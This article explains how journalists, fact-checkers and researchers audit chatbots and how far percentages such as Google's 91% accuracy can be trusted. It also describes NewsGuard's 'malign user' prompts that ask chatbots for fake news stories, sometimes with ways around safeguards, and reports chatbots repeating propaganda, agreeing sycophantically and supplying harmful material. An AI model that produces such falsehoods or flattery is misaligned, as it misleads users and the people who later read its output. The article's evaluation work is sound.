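# How civil society groups and journalists audit chatbots, and how far their findings can be trusted

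## What an outside audit of a chatbot is and what it can claim

An outside audit of a chatbot is a planned test by people who do not work for the company that makes it and who publish their findings. The testers ask the chatbot a list of questions, save the answers, sort them into acceptable and unacceptable, and usually summarize the results as a percentage. The method is older than chatbots. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) traces it to the "algorithm audits" that researchers first ran on systems that predict, classify or recommend. In those audits, researchers give a system many inputs and compare its outputs for different groups of people, without seeing how the system works inside.

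Most readers see only the percentage from an audit. In April 2026 the New York Times reported that AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google places above its search results, were accurate 91% of the time (the Miami Herald reprinted the article as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*). Because the company handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, the Times concluded that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour.

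The 91% is a share of SimpleQA questions, not of Google searches. SimpleQA is a list of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, and Oumi, the start-up that ran the test for the newspaper, typed in its questions. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the people writing the questions looked at four answers from OpenAI's own models and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. Every question also needed a single answer that would never change and that someone could have found by the end of 2023. One of the questions asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

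The test used questions that a model had already answered wrongly, which probably makes Google look worse than it is on everyday searches. It also left out recent events, which probably makes Google look better. The article opens with a man who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read that there were no credible reports of his death. Hogan died in 2025, so the test could not have included that question.

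Oumi's 91% is a share of the overviews it was "able to assess", not of all 4,326 questions. Its software retried a search several times when no overview appeared, and analysed only overviews whose citations it could trace to an exact passage. Wei and colleagues also estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so up to a third of the 9% of overviews marked wrong could in principle be mistakes in the test rather than Google's.

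The hourly figure is even weaker. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. This calculation works only if every search produces an overview and overviews fail as often on ordinary searches as on trivia questions. Oumi's retries show that the first assumption is false, and nobody tested the second.

Google's spokesperson objected that the study "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google", and that SimpleQA contains errors. Google prefers its own corrected subset, introduced in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), which also criticized the original questions for coming from too narrow a range of documents. Oumi replied that the scores of Gemini, Google's model, on the two lists are within about 3% of each other. This reasonably answers the complaint about errors but not the one about what people search for, because both lists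 contain the same sort of question. The 91% is a reasonable measurement of how Google handled a particular kind of trivia in February 2026, but multiplying it by 5 trillion searches is unreliable because those searches may not resemble the test questions.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a model, a program trained on a huge amount of text. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. Software picks one at random, according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Suppose someone asks when Bob Marley's home became a museum, and the model gives 1986 a probability of 0.7 and 1987 a probability of 0.25. Most people who ask will get the correct year, 1986, but one in four will get 1987, the answer Google happened to give in Oumi's test. As the Miami Herald article points out, the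 same query can produce an accurate answer and a wrong one seconds apart.

A chatbot is a product with several layers around a model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ones. The company puts hidden instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's words. A router may send the question to one of several models. Web search may add pages for the model to read. Memory of earlier chats and account settings may influence the answer, and a filter may block it. In 2024, researchers at the campaign group AI Forensics and their co-authors found that Microsoft's Copilot gave a stock refusal to many election questions, and the web page's code suggested that a separate layer did the blocking (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025, *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*). Companies can change any of these layers at any time without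 telling anyone.

An outside auditor sees only the prompt and the answer. Wang and colleagues tried unusually hard to control the other conditions, using matching subscriptions, a single network, a fresh browser for each trial and no chat history, but they still could not confirm which exact version of a model had answered them. Oumi could not know what text Google had given Gemini, and that makes a failure hard to explain. One of the pages Google cited for the Marley answer was a Wikipedia article giving both 1986 and 1987, so the error may have come from the search step, from random sampling in the model, or from both, and nobody outside Google can tell which.

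Some auditors do get access to a company's internal information. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want this to become normal, with auditors examining model internals and training records and interviewing staff, all under confidentiality. They also report that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI tools, concludes that outside tests give a lower bound on the true failure rate, since testers can confirm only the failures that show in the output. This is roughly right for the prompts tested, provided the raters don't mark acceptable answers as failures. But the measured rate is not necessarily a lower bound for everyday use, because a list of trick questions can easily produce an error rate far above what ordinary users encounter.

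### Who runs these audits

The auditors are a mixed group:

- Public broadcasters: 22 of them tested four chatbots on news questions for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the source of the much-repeated 45% of answers with a significant issue (the EBU is the European Broadcasting Union).
- Newspapers: the New York Times commissioned Oumi's test of Google.
- Fact-checkers: for Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them by hand.
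- Consumer bodies: Which? tried AI tools on British consumer questions and found repeated errors, the tax-free savings allowance among them.
- Campaign groups: AI Forensics measured how often chatbots refused election questions in ten languages.
- Ratings companies: NewsGuard, which tracks false claims online, tests chatbots with "innocent", "leading" and "malign actor" prompts, as NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains.
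- University centres: Columbia's Tow Center compared eight AI search engines on how they cite news, and found them all bad at it, in the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

Several of these auditors have a stake in the results. Oumi's account of its Google test also advertises its software for detecting unsupported claims. The broadcasters want more control over how chatbots use their journalism, and they ask for it in the same report as their findings. These interests don't make a figure wrong, but they are a good reason to check a study's design before accepting its headline figure.

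### What the percentage is supposed to measure

An audit collects a few hundred or a few thousand answers, and almost nobody cares about those particular answers. The interest lies in what the chatbot does for its users in general. Written out, the quantity is an average:

E(v) = Σ w(p, u, d) × f(v, p, u, d)

Here v is a stated version of the chatbot, p a prompt, u a user with their settings and location, and d a date. The chance that the answer fails is f, which testers can estimate only by running the same prompt repeatedly in fresh conversations. The weight w is how common that combination of prompt, user and date is in real use, and the weights add up to 1. The formula includes the date even when the version stays fixed, because the web pages the chatbot searches keep changing.

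The weights given to different kinds of question affect an audit's error rate more than people expect. If a chatbot fails on 2% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, and nine in ten real questions are easy, its users meet an error rate of 5.8%. An audit that splits its prompts evenly between easy and hard will report 21%. Both averages are correct, but the second is based on a larger share of hard questions than users actually ask. Failure rates vary this much within real prompt sets. In the EBU's study, significant issues other than sourcing affected 9% of answers about how many countries would host the World Cup and 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war.

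In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), statisticians at NIST, the US standards agency, distinguish "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". The first is the score on a fixed list of questions, and the second is the score over the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the list is only a sample from that universe. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the list but not in general, as NIST's summary, *New Report*, points out. Even generalized accuracy covers only *similar* questions. For Oumi's test, that means more trivia of the SimpleQA kind, which is very different from what people type into Google.

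### Four kinds of claim

Auditors make four kinds of claim, and the evidence that settles one may be useless for another. Some findings don't require an estimate of a chatbot's average behavior. The examples below use two imaginary chatbots, Alder and Birch.

| Claim | Invented example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: a failure can happen | "On 3 March Alder gave a tester the wrong polling day." | One saved answer, with its prompt, date and version, and proof of the right day |
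| Prevalence: how often it happens | "Alder gets 12% of British voters' questions wrong." | Prompts that stand for what voters ask, repeats, written scoring rules, and a range for how far chance could have moved the figure |
| Comparison: one chatbot fails more than another | "Alder gets more voting questions wrong than Birch." | The same prompts, access, dates and scoring for both, and a gap too large for chance |
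| Trend: failures are rising or falling | "Alder's errors doubled between March and September." | The same prompts and scoring at both dates, and a record of which version answered |

Claims that a chatbot can fail in a particular way need the least evidence and are the hardest to refute. Full Fact (2026) published a set of them in August, documenting individual cases in which chatbots gave false information about faked images, wars and royal quarrels. The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain wrote a blog post that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, and a day later Google's AI placed him first. Google's spokesperson called most examples of this sort "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". That would be a serious objection to a claim about how often the failure occurs, but Germain had shown only that the trick works, and one search is enough to show that.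 However, an audit that finds no failure in fifty answers doesn't prove that the failure can't happen.

A comparison between two chatbots can hold up even if the prompts are unusual, because both get the same prompts, but the ranking then applies only to prompts of that kind. Claims about trends are fragile because many things can change between two dates. Stanusch and colleagues retested Copilot three months after their first tests and found that it blocked 30% of their English questions about the EU election, down from 90%. They ran the second round by hand, while much of the first had been automated. That difference would be a concern if the fall were five percentage points, but it hardly matters for a fall of 60.

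### The steps of an audit

Auditors usually start by choosing prompts and getting access to the chatbot. They then run the prompts repeatedly, score the answers, calculate the results, publish them, and later repeat the audit. An audit can go wrong at any of these steps.

An audit starts with choosing prompts, and a careless mix can produce results that don't reflect any real user's experience. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five adversarial ones for each of ten US states. The adversarial questions were built around disputed claims to bring out failures. A single error rate over all 20 would represent voters only if a quarter of their questions were about old controversies. ISD avoids this problem by measuring accuracy and the handling of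 disputed claims separately.

Access means the route by which prompts reach the chatbot. The public uses a website or phone app, while software developers use an API, a programming interface that usually leaves out the layers the app adds. Testers who use the API may therefore be measuring something voters never see. When Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported API results in 2024, a Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because Llama 2 was a model for developers. Proof News had acknowledged the limitation, and countered that many apps voters use run on the same APIs.

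An audit that repeats each question too few times will miss how much the answers vary. Twenty prompts in ten states and two languages make 400 combinations, and ISD collected 400 answers per model, so it ran each combination once. If a chatbot fails a question 30% of the time, a single run will miss the problem 70% of the time. Over hundreds of prompts, these chance errors partly cancel out, so the overall result is more reliable than the result for any single question.

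An audit's failure rate can depend more on how it defines failure than on how the chatbot behaves. Oumi counted 91% of Google's overviews as correct, but only 39% of the same overviews as both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited.

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking of chatbots by error rate. In Wei and colleagues' results for two 2024 models, Claude 3 Haiku answered 20% of SimpleQA's questions wrongly and GPT-4o 61%, so Haiku looks three times as reliable. But Haiku declined to answer three-quarters of the questions. It got 79% of those it attempted wrong, against about 62% for GPT-4o.

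Published accounts of an audit often omit the conditions under which its findings hold. The newspaper article said the Google test was based on 4,326 searches, but readers had to find Oumi's own post to learn about the overviews that were left out. In its press release, the EBU (2025) referred to "45% of all AI answers", but the study covered 2,709 answers to 30 questions. Full Fact, by contrast, printed its questions and model answers in an appendix, so readers can challenge them.

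Repeated audits can't be compared reliably if the product starts giving a different kind of response between rounds. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. CyberScoop reported that between the two rounds of States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a study of voter questions in the United States, Google's AI stopped writing summaries for election queries in private browsing mode and showed only links. An auditor who counts wrong summaries would record fewer errors in that mode, although Google's AI had not become any better at answering the questions.

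## Choosing the prompts

An auditor who wants to say how often chatbots mislead voters must first decide what counts as a voter's question. In survey statistics, the target population is everything the claim is about, such as all the questions British people ask chatbots during an election campaign. The sampling frame is the list the auditor takes prompts from, and the sample is the set of prompts testers type in. If the frame covers the population and the auditor draws from it at random, the error rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the rate in the population, and the auditor can calculate how much the two might differ by chance.

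In most chatbot audits, the auditors put together a list of prompts by hand, as the EBU's broadcasters did with their 30 core questions. Statisticians call such a list a purposive sample. A random sample would have to be drawn from a record of what people ask, and only the companies hold complete records. It would also waste most of the effort. If one conversation in a thousand is about voting, a random 3,000 conversations would contain about three on the subject, among thousands of requests to polish an email or fix some code, which have no single right answer to check.

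In a purposive sample, the choice of topics can itself produce a finding. For *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (2026), Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues chose two sensitive topics in each of 15 countries and had experts rate the chatbots' descriptions from 1 to 5. The United Kingdom averaged 4.69 for neutrality and Argentina 3.75. The study links such gaps to how much English-language material exists about each country. But the British topics were the National Health Service and immigration, while the Argentine ones were the military dictatorship and how the country remembers it. Across the study, chatbots scored higher on social policy than on historical memory and corruption. Because no Argentine topic covered social policy, the gap between the countries may partly reflect the choice of topics.

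### Where the questions come from

Search queries are the closest public substitute for a log of chatbot prompts. Search companies reveal some of them through autocomplete suggestions and lists of trending searches, which auditors can turn into prompts. These prompts reflect things real people wanted to know, but the public lists favour popular queries over rare ones, and a few keywords in a search box are a poor guide to how someone explains a problem to a chatbot.

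Other auditors begin with questions that already have checked answers. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* used questions compiled before the British general election of July 2024. Its researchers took every question with a clearly identifiable answer from voter guides by the BBC, the Electoral Commission and others, and added every election fact-check from Full Fact and the news agency PA Media. Removing duplicates left 100 questions, of which 45 were on procedure and basic facts, 48 on claims that fact-checkers had examined and seven on policy. One asked for the date of the election, and another asked whether a Labour government would mean a £2,000 tax rise for every working family.

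The Reuters Institute's researchers used everything in a sampling frame they could describe, which is better than picking favourites, but the frame is still some way from matching what voters asked. ChatGPT got 78% of the 100 questions right and Perplexity 83%, but nearly half the questions were fact-checks because fact-checkers had published so many. Voters may have wondered about such claims much more or much less often than that share suggests. The Reuters Institute acknowledged that some kinds of question were harder than others and that its list might not represent what the public asked.

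*Can you trust AI?*, by Laughlin, describes how Which? tested six AI tools on everyday problems in September 2025, using 40 "common questions" on money, law, health and consumer rights. Testers gave one question in each area a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. One asked how to invest a £25,000 annual Isa allowance, when the limit on these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. People do misremember such limits, so the question is a fair test, though the share of flawed questions, four in 40, is a guess at how often people make such mistakes. Which? also surveyed 4,189 adults, and about one in five said they always or often rely on AI for medical advice, against just over one in ten for legal advice. Figures like these could serve as rough weights for the four areas, though Laughlin doesn't mention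 using them that way.

A language model can write far more questions than any team of people. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, copied the text of 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website. They had the model Qwen write nine questions per page, each from an imagined person with a given age, education, income and region, along with the answer that the page supports. Questions written by models tend to sound stiff, so the researchers steered the phrasing towards that of Reddit posts. After cleaning, the set held 22,066 pairs of questions and answers. Three people checked a sample of 100.

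Using so many questions reduces the role of chance, but it can't correct for the source they were drawn from. Because every page yields nine questions, a topic's share depends on how many pages the government has written about it. A page that hardly anyone reads counts as much as the most popular one. Majithia and colleagues say that the uneven mix of topics reflects the structure of the website "rather than sampling bias". That is right if the aim is to test how well models know gov.uk, but the mix is a sampling bias if the results are used to make claims about what citizens ask. The same paper cites a study from Ontario in which most queries from citizens concerned things like recreation and leisure, which have little to do with government.

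Auditors can also draw their questions from news articles. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) generated 2,100 multiple-choice questions over 14 days from each day's BBC reporting in six languages. One asked for the time and place of a Lamborghini crash in the Indian city of Kanpur. Such a question tests whether a chatbot found the right facts, but probably few people would ask it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and then came first in the test with 95.6%, just ahead of Grok 4 with 95.0%. Suzgun and colleagues caution against reading much into this small gap, because a model may find questions in its own phrasing easier.

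### One false claim, three kinds of user

NewsGuard starts from claims that it already knows to be false. For NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts pick ten claims from the company's catalogue, on subjects such as politics, health and international affairs. They write three prompts for each claim, in the voices of three personas:

- The innocent user asks neutrally. One such prompt asked whether millions of Taiwanese had signed an online petition to impeach their president.
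- The leading user takes the claim for granted and wants details. One asked which Iranian force had struck an Israeli military communications centre. The site was a civilian one, and the Lebanese group Hezbollah had hit it.
- The malign user wants material that spreads the claim, and sometimes adds instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. One ordered a breaking news story about Iran shooting down an American F-15.

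That makes 30 prompts for each chatbot. Analysts then mark each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation.

Two of NewsGuard's three personas are designed to provoke falsehoods, which is an obvious objection to the method. NewsGuard defends this as "a feature, not a bug". It argues that some people come to a chatbot with an agenda they want confirmed, and that propagandists use chatbots to mass-produce false stories. Its analysts say they have seen all three kinds of user in practice.

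This argument justifies including the leading and malign prompts, because it shows that such users exist. But a simple average over the three forms is representative only if these users send two-thirds of all prompts, which the argument doesn't show. The malign form also measures a different kind of failure. Someone who orders a fake news story either knows it is false or doesn't care, so if the chatbot writes it, the harm falls on whoever reads it later. That is a missing safeguard, whereas a wrong answer to an innocent question misleads the person who asked.

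A chatbot's failure rate can vary greatly with the form of the prompt. *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) reported that Le Chat repeated false claims about the Iran war in half of its English answers. It failed on one of the ten innocent prompts, six of the ten leading prompts and eight of the ten malign prompts. Hardly anyone using Le Chat would experience the overall 50% failure rate. A person who asks neutral questions would see a rate nearer 10%, though that figure has a wide margin of error because it comes from ten prompts.

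An invented example shows how much the results depend on the mix of prompts. Suppose testers measure the failure rates of two chatbots, Alder and Birch, on each form of prompt, and then average the rates in three ways.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent prompts | 5% | 10% |
| Leading prompts | 20% | 25% |
| Malign prompts | 65% | 40% |
| Pooled, one third of each form | 30% | 25% |
| Pooled, innocent and leading only, half each | 12.5% | 17.5% |
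| Pooled, 90% innocent, 9% leading, 1% malign | 7% | 12% |

Alder's error rate falls from 30% to 7% across the rows of averages, and it goes from being the worse chatbot to the better one, even though neither chatbot's behaviour changes. If an auditor publishes the first three rows, readers can work out the average for whatever mix of prompts they choose, which they can't do from a single pooled figure.

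In NewsGuard's test of voice assistants, described by Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) in *Risky AI*, the breakdown by type of prompt matters more than the total. ChatGPT Voice repeated false claims in 13 of 60 answers (22%) and Gemini Live in 14 (23%). The chart reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* shows that each failed on only 5% of innocent prompts, but ChatGPT failed on 50% of malign prompts and Gemini on 45%. (NewsGuard's opening paragraph swaps these last two figures, but only the chart's version adds up to 13 and 14.) Both products failed mostly by reading out a fake radio report on request.

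By July 2026 NewsGuard had partly changed its practice. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) gave a headline rate that combined innocent and leading prompts as "typical user prompts" and excluded malign ones. This is a clear improvement, but the Le Chat results suggest that even innocent and leading prompts shouldn't be averaged together.

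An audit's results depend on which claims it tests as well as how the prompts are phrased. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reports that in June 2025 NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether flight-tracking data showed that China had sent cargo planes with military aid to Iran. Although the question was neutral, six of the 11 repeated the claim as fact. NewsGuard asked only six days after the story first appeared, when the Telegraph and an Australian news site were also spreading it. Chatbots repeated this claim more widely than any other that month, so the result shows that they can do badly on a neutral question but is little evidence of how they usually do.

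### Why chatbots did well in NPR's test

The chatbots did much better in a test that NewsGuard ran with the American broadcaster NPR in mid-July 2026. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, researchers took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote one neutral and one leading question about each, and typed the 30 questions by hand into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. On average, the chatbots debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

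A year earlier, NewsGuard (2025) had reported that leading chatbots spread false claims 35% of the time, and its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate for January at more than 28%. The chatbots may have improved since, but the tests also differ in ways that would lower the failure rate even if they hadn't.

The largest difference is probably that NPR used no malign prompts. If chatbots failed on 25% of innocent and leading prompts and 55% of malign ones, the average across the three forms, weighted equally, would be 35%, the same as the August 2025 rate. A malign rate of 55% would not be unusual, given that Le Chat's was 80%.

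NPR also tested only the six most commonly used chatbots. NewsGuard usually tests more, and three that NPR left out (DeepSeek, Mistral's chatbot and You.com's assistant) had some of the worst results in July 2026. NewsGuard tests claims in the month when they are spreading, while some of NPR's were seven months old, so fact-checkers had time to publish corrections that a chatbot could find. NPR cites work by the Zurich researcher Morgan Wack, who found that AI tools give wrong information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

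NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it began by correcting the claim, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. It counted muddled answers as failures, so lenient scoring doesn't explain the result.

The contrast shrinks further next to NewsGuard's own audit from the same month, in which Lin and Blachez found that 11 chatbots repeated pro-China claims in 24% of their English answers to innocent and leading prompts. The two tests used different claims and scoring, but both found a failure rate of around a quarter. NPR said the chatbots did "surprisingly well" partly because it had also run the same questions through ordinary search engines, where the first page of results failed to challenge the false narrative more often than the chatbots did. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than either.

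Google's products did well, but the company still objected that the queries were "rare" and unlike normal use, much as it had objected to Oumi's questions. This objection doesn't undermine NPR's comparison with search engines, since the chatbots and search engines were given the same questions.

### Wording, language and long conversations

Small changes in wording can determine whether a chatbot answers a question. In the Reuters Institute's test, ChatGPT answered when asked whether Labour could expect to do better than at the last election. Asked almost the same question about the Conservatives, it replied that it had no information about the results. An auditor who had asked only one of these questions would have recorded a success or a failure without knowing that changing a few words could reverse the result. Auditors can guard against this by writing several versions of each question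 and reporting how much the results vary between them.

The format of the question matters too. Suzgun and colleagues took one day's questions and removed the five answer options, so the chatbots had to answer in their own words. Accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%, but the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same.

A false detail in the question lowers accuracy even more. The same researchers altered one fact in questions about American and Canadian news, for instance by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Four leading models scored between 88% and 96% on the unaltered questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that scores on the altered questions ranged from 70% for Grok 4 to 19% for GPT-5. Noticing the error didn't guarantee a right answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly.

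This seems to conflict with NPR's result, since half of NPR's questions also had false premises. The difference is probably due to where the falsehoods came from. NPR used propaganda that had circulated for weeks or months and that fact-checkers had examined, so a web search could turn up a correction. Suzgun and colleagues made up their errors for the test, so no one had published corrections of them. Ordinary users who mix up a name or a date make errors more like those. Since prompts labelled "leading" can differ greatly in difficulty, an audit needs to print examples of the ones it used.

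An auditor testing in several languages must either translate one list of prompts or write a new list for each language from local sources. Translation keeps the subject constant, while a new list comes closer to what speakers of the language might ask but changes the subject along with the language. NewsGuard translates its prompts. Lin and Blachez found that chatbots repeated pro-China claims in 33% of Mandarin answers and 24% of English answers. The subject made a larger difference than the language, since the English rate was 33% for claims about Taiwan and 15% for claims about the West. A different choice of claims could therefore easily have hidden or doubled the gap between the languages.

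Le Chat's results are a clearer example. Blachez reports that in July 2025, on claims about France and its president, Le Chat failed more often in English (58%) than in French (40%). In April 2026, on claims about the Iran war, it failed on 17 of 30 answers in French and 15 of 30 in English. A difference of two answers could be chance, but the earlier gap had certainly not carried over. Larger gaps may be more reliable. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, tested ten chatbots in seven languages and found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, counting non-responses as failures.

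Suzgun and colleagues used local sources instead. The six models they tested averaged 79% on questions from BBC Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other five languages. Part of the gap arose because BBC Hindi ran more local, transport and education stories, on which the models did worse in every language. When the researchers compared questions on the same topic, the gap narrowed but remained. The models often answered Hindi questions using English pages that gave different figures. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one model answered 10%, but the figure in the Hindi article was 7%. A translated list of international questions might not have revealed this weakness.

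All of these prompt sets consist mainly of single questions, while many people talk to a chatbot at length. The model receives the earlier messages along with the new one, so a mistake, a mood or a user's insistence can affect later answers. Dragomir and colleagues say that their short, neutral prompts don't show how chatbots behave in extended chats or under adversarial prompting. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert who spoke to NPR, says that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better second answer. But a user who argues for a conspiracy theory over 40 messages may well get worse answers.

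Auditors can write follow-up messages in advance, but the script may stop making sense after the first unexpected reply. A human tester can improvise, but nobody can repeat the conversation exactly. A second model can also play the user, which is cheap and flexible, but the results depend on how well it imitates people. If auditors haven't tried any of these methods, a low error rate on single questions is weak evidence of how a chatbot performs in long conversations.

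### What real usage data would add

Auditors can learn from surveys roughly how many people use chatbots for a given purpose, but not what those people type. Suzgun and colleagues, for instance, cite a finding that about one in ten American adults consult chatbots for news at least sometimes. The logs of what people type are held by OpenAI, Google and the other companies that run chatbots. Outsiders therefore can't check Google's claim that NPR's queries are rare, and the statement NPR quotes gives no number.

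Usage data would mainly let auditors weight the results they already have. Without releasing anyone's conversations, a company could publish what share of prompts concern elections or health, how many come in each language, how long conversations last, and how often a question assumes something false. If Le Chat's users sent no malign prompts, its failure rate on war claims like NewsGuard's would be 10% plus half the share of leading questions. That gives 12.5% if 5% of the questions are leading, and 35% if half are. Ten prompts per form are too few to trust either figure, but the range shows how much the failure rate depends on a number that only the company can measure.

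Auditors would still need to pick some prompts by hand, because logs collected before a war contain few questions about it, and a dangerous request may be too rare to appear in any sample of reasonable size. An auditor with access to logs could group the questions by subject and draw at random from each group. The auditor could include many more election questions than their share of traffic, then weight the results to correct for this. Without access, auditors could ask volunteers to export and donate their chat histories, although volunteers may not ask the same things as everyone else.

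## Testing through the app or through the API

Because the API leaves out most of the layers that a company adds in its app, the same prompts can give different results by the two routes. The main differences are these:

| Layer | In the app | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | The company writes them and can change them at any time | None, unless the tester adds some |
| Choice of model | A router may pick the model without telling the user | The tester names the model |
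| Web search | Often starts automatically | Usually off until the tester turns it on |
| Memory | Earlier chats may influence the answer | None, unless the tester sends earlier messages too |
| Age and account settings | Come from the user's account | None |
| Filters | May block a prompt or replace an answer | Usually fewer |
| Randomness and amount of reasoning | The company decides | The tester can often adjust both |

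Testing through the API is fast and cheap. Software can send thousands of prompts overnight to the same named model with the same settings, and another auditor can repeat the procedure later. Testing through the app measures the product people use, but it is slow, and when an answer changes, the auditor can't tell which layer of the product caused the change.

Whether to test through the app or the API depends on the claim. If a shop builds a customer-service bot on a company's API, an API test is good evidence about that bot's underlying model. A claim about what voters or teenagers read on their phones requires testing the app. Problems arise when auditors test the API but the headline names the app. Until 2026, there was little evidence on how much difference the choice between them makes.

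### The Stanford comparison

Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues, whose Stanford study listed the layers of a chatbot, measured the difference between the app and the API. They tested seven systems: two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in fast and thinking modes. For each, they found the API model that seemed to match the app.

The prompts came from nine benchmarks, which are standard tests with known answers. Six cover general abilities such as school mathematics and science. The other three cover social stereotypes, specialist facts and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whoever is asking). The researchers ran each of the 1,458 prompts five times by each route.

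Their software opened a fresh browser for each trial, waited until every session, including the API ones, was ready, and then submitted all the prompts within seconds of each other. A company update between the two tests therefore couldn't explain a difference. The researchers also switched off memory and tools such as web search. They couldn't switch off Gemini's search, so they added a line to each Gemini prompt asking it not to search. The same program then scored the answers from the app and the API.

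On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did better through the API, by between 1.9 points (Gemini in thinking mode) and 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). Answers were also more consistent through the API, where two runs of the same prompt were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% in the app.

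The gap varied widely between benchmarks. It was about 0.3 points on science exam questions but almost 12 on the sycophancy benchmark. Each pair of prompts in that benchmark describes a dispute from one person's side, then rewrites it so that the writer is in the wrong. A model fails if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on 73% of the pairs through the API and 44% in the app. Without this benchmark, the average gap would be about 2.4 points.

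In seven of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, the system scored higher in the app than through the API. Switching from the API to the app could also reverse a ranking. On a fill-in-the-missing-word test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92% to 87% through the API, but Haiku was slightly ahead in the app, 89% to 88%. API rankings were least reliable when scores were close.

### Trying to imitate the app

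Wang and colleagues tried two ways of making the API behave like the app, which could let auditors test both quickly and realistically.

They first added hidden instructions to the API, using publicly circulating copies of the companies' system prompts. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the app's but hardly changed the average accuracy gap. Some results moved further from the app's. On the sycophancy benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68% in the app and 79% through the API, which rose to 88% with the added instructions. Gemini's fast mode fell from 86% to 56% through the API, well below the app's 67%. The copies may be incomplete or out of date, so the real instructions could still explain part of the gap.

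The researchers then varied how randomly the model picks its words, which made no significant difference to accuracy in any of eight tests. Changing how much the model reasons before answering made a small but significant difference in one of eight. They tried these settings on only four models and two benchmarks, so the effects could be larger elsewhere.

The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Because the apps don't show their exact model versions, part of the gap may come from comparing two different models. The researchers tested only one subscription tier per company (a business tier for ChatGPT) and used exam-style questions instead of ordinary conversation. According to the paper's main text, every prompt got a new chat, but according to an appendix, the 200 questions on stereotypes ran one after another in a single session. This probably didn't matter,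 because when the researchers repeated those questions in new chats on two systems, the scores changed by less than a point.

For audits of news or elections, a bigger problem is that the study switched off search and memory. This was sensible for a clean comparison, but search probably matters most for questions about yesterday's events. An auditor therefore can't estimate how the app would perform on voters' questions by subtracting 3.4 points from an API result.

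### The app can be safer or less safe

A chatbot's app can be more or less likely than its API to supply harmful material, even though companies add protections to apps for the public. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) measured how often chatbots supplied harmful material of the kinds listed in a Canadian online safety bill. The study was done for the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group based at McGill University in Canada. Through the API, ChatGPT and Gemini each supplied such material in 62% of test conversations. In the app, the rate was 38% for ChatGPT and 67% for Gemini. Claude's rate through the API was 2%. Meta AI had no public API at the time, and its rate in the app was 5%.

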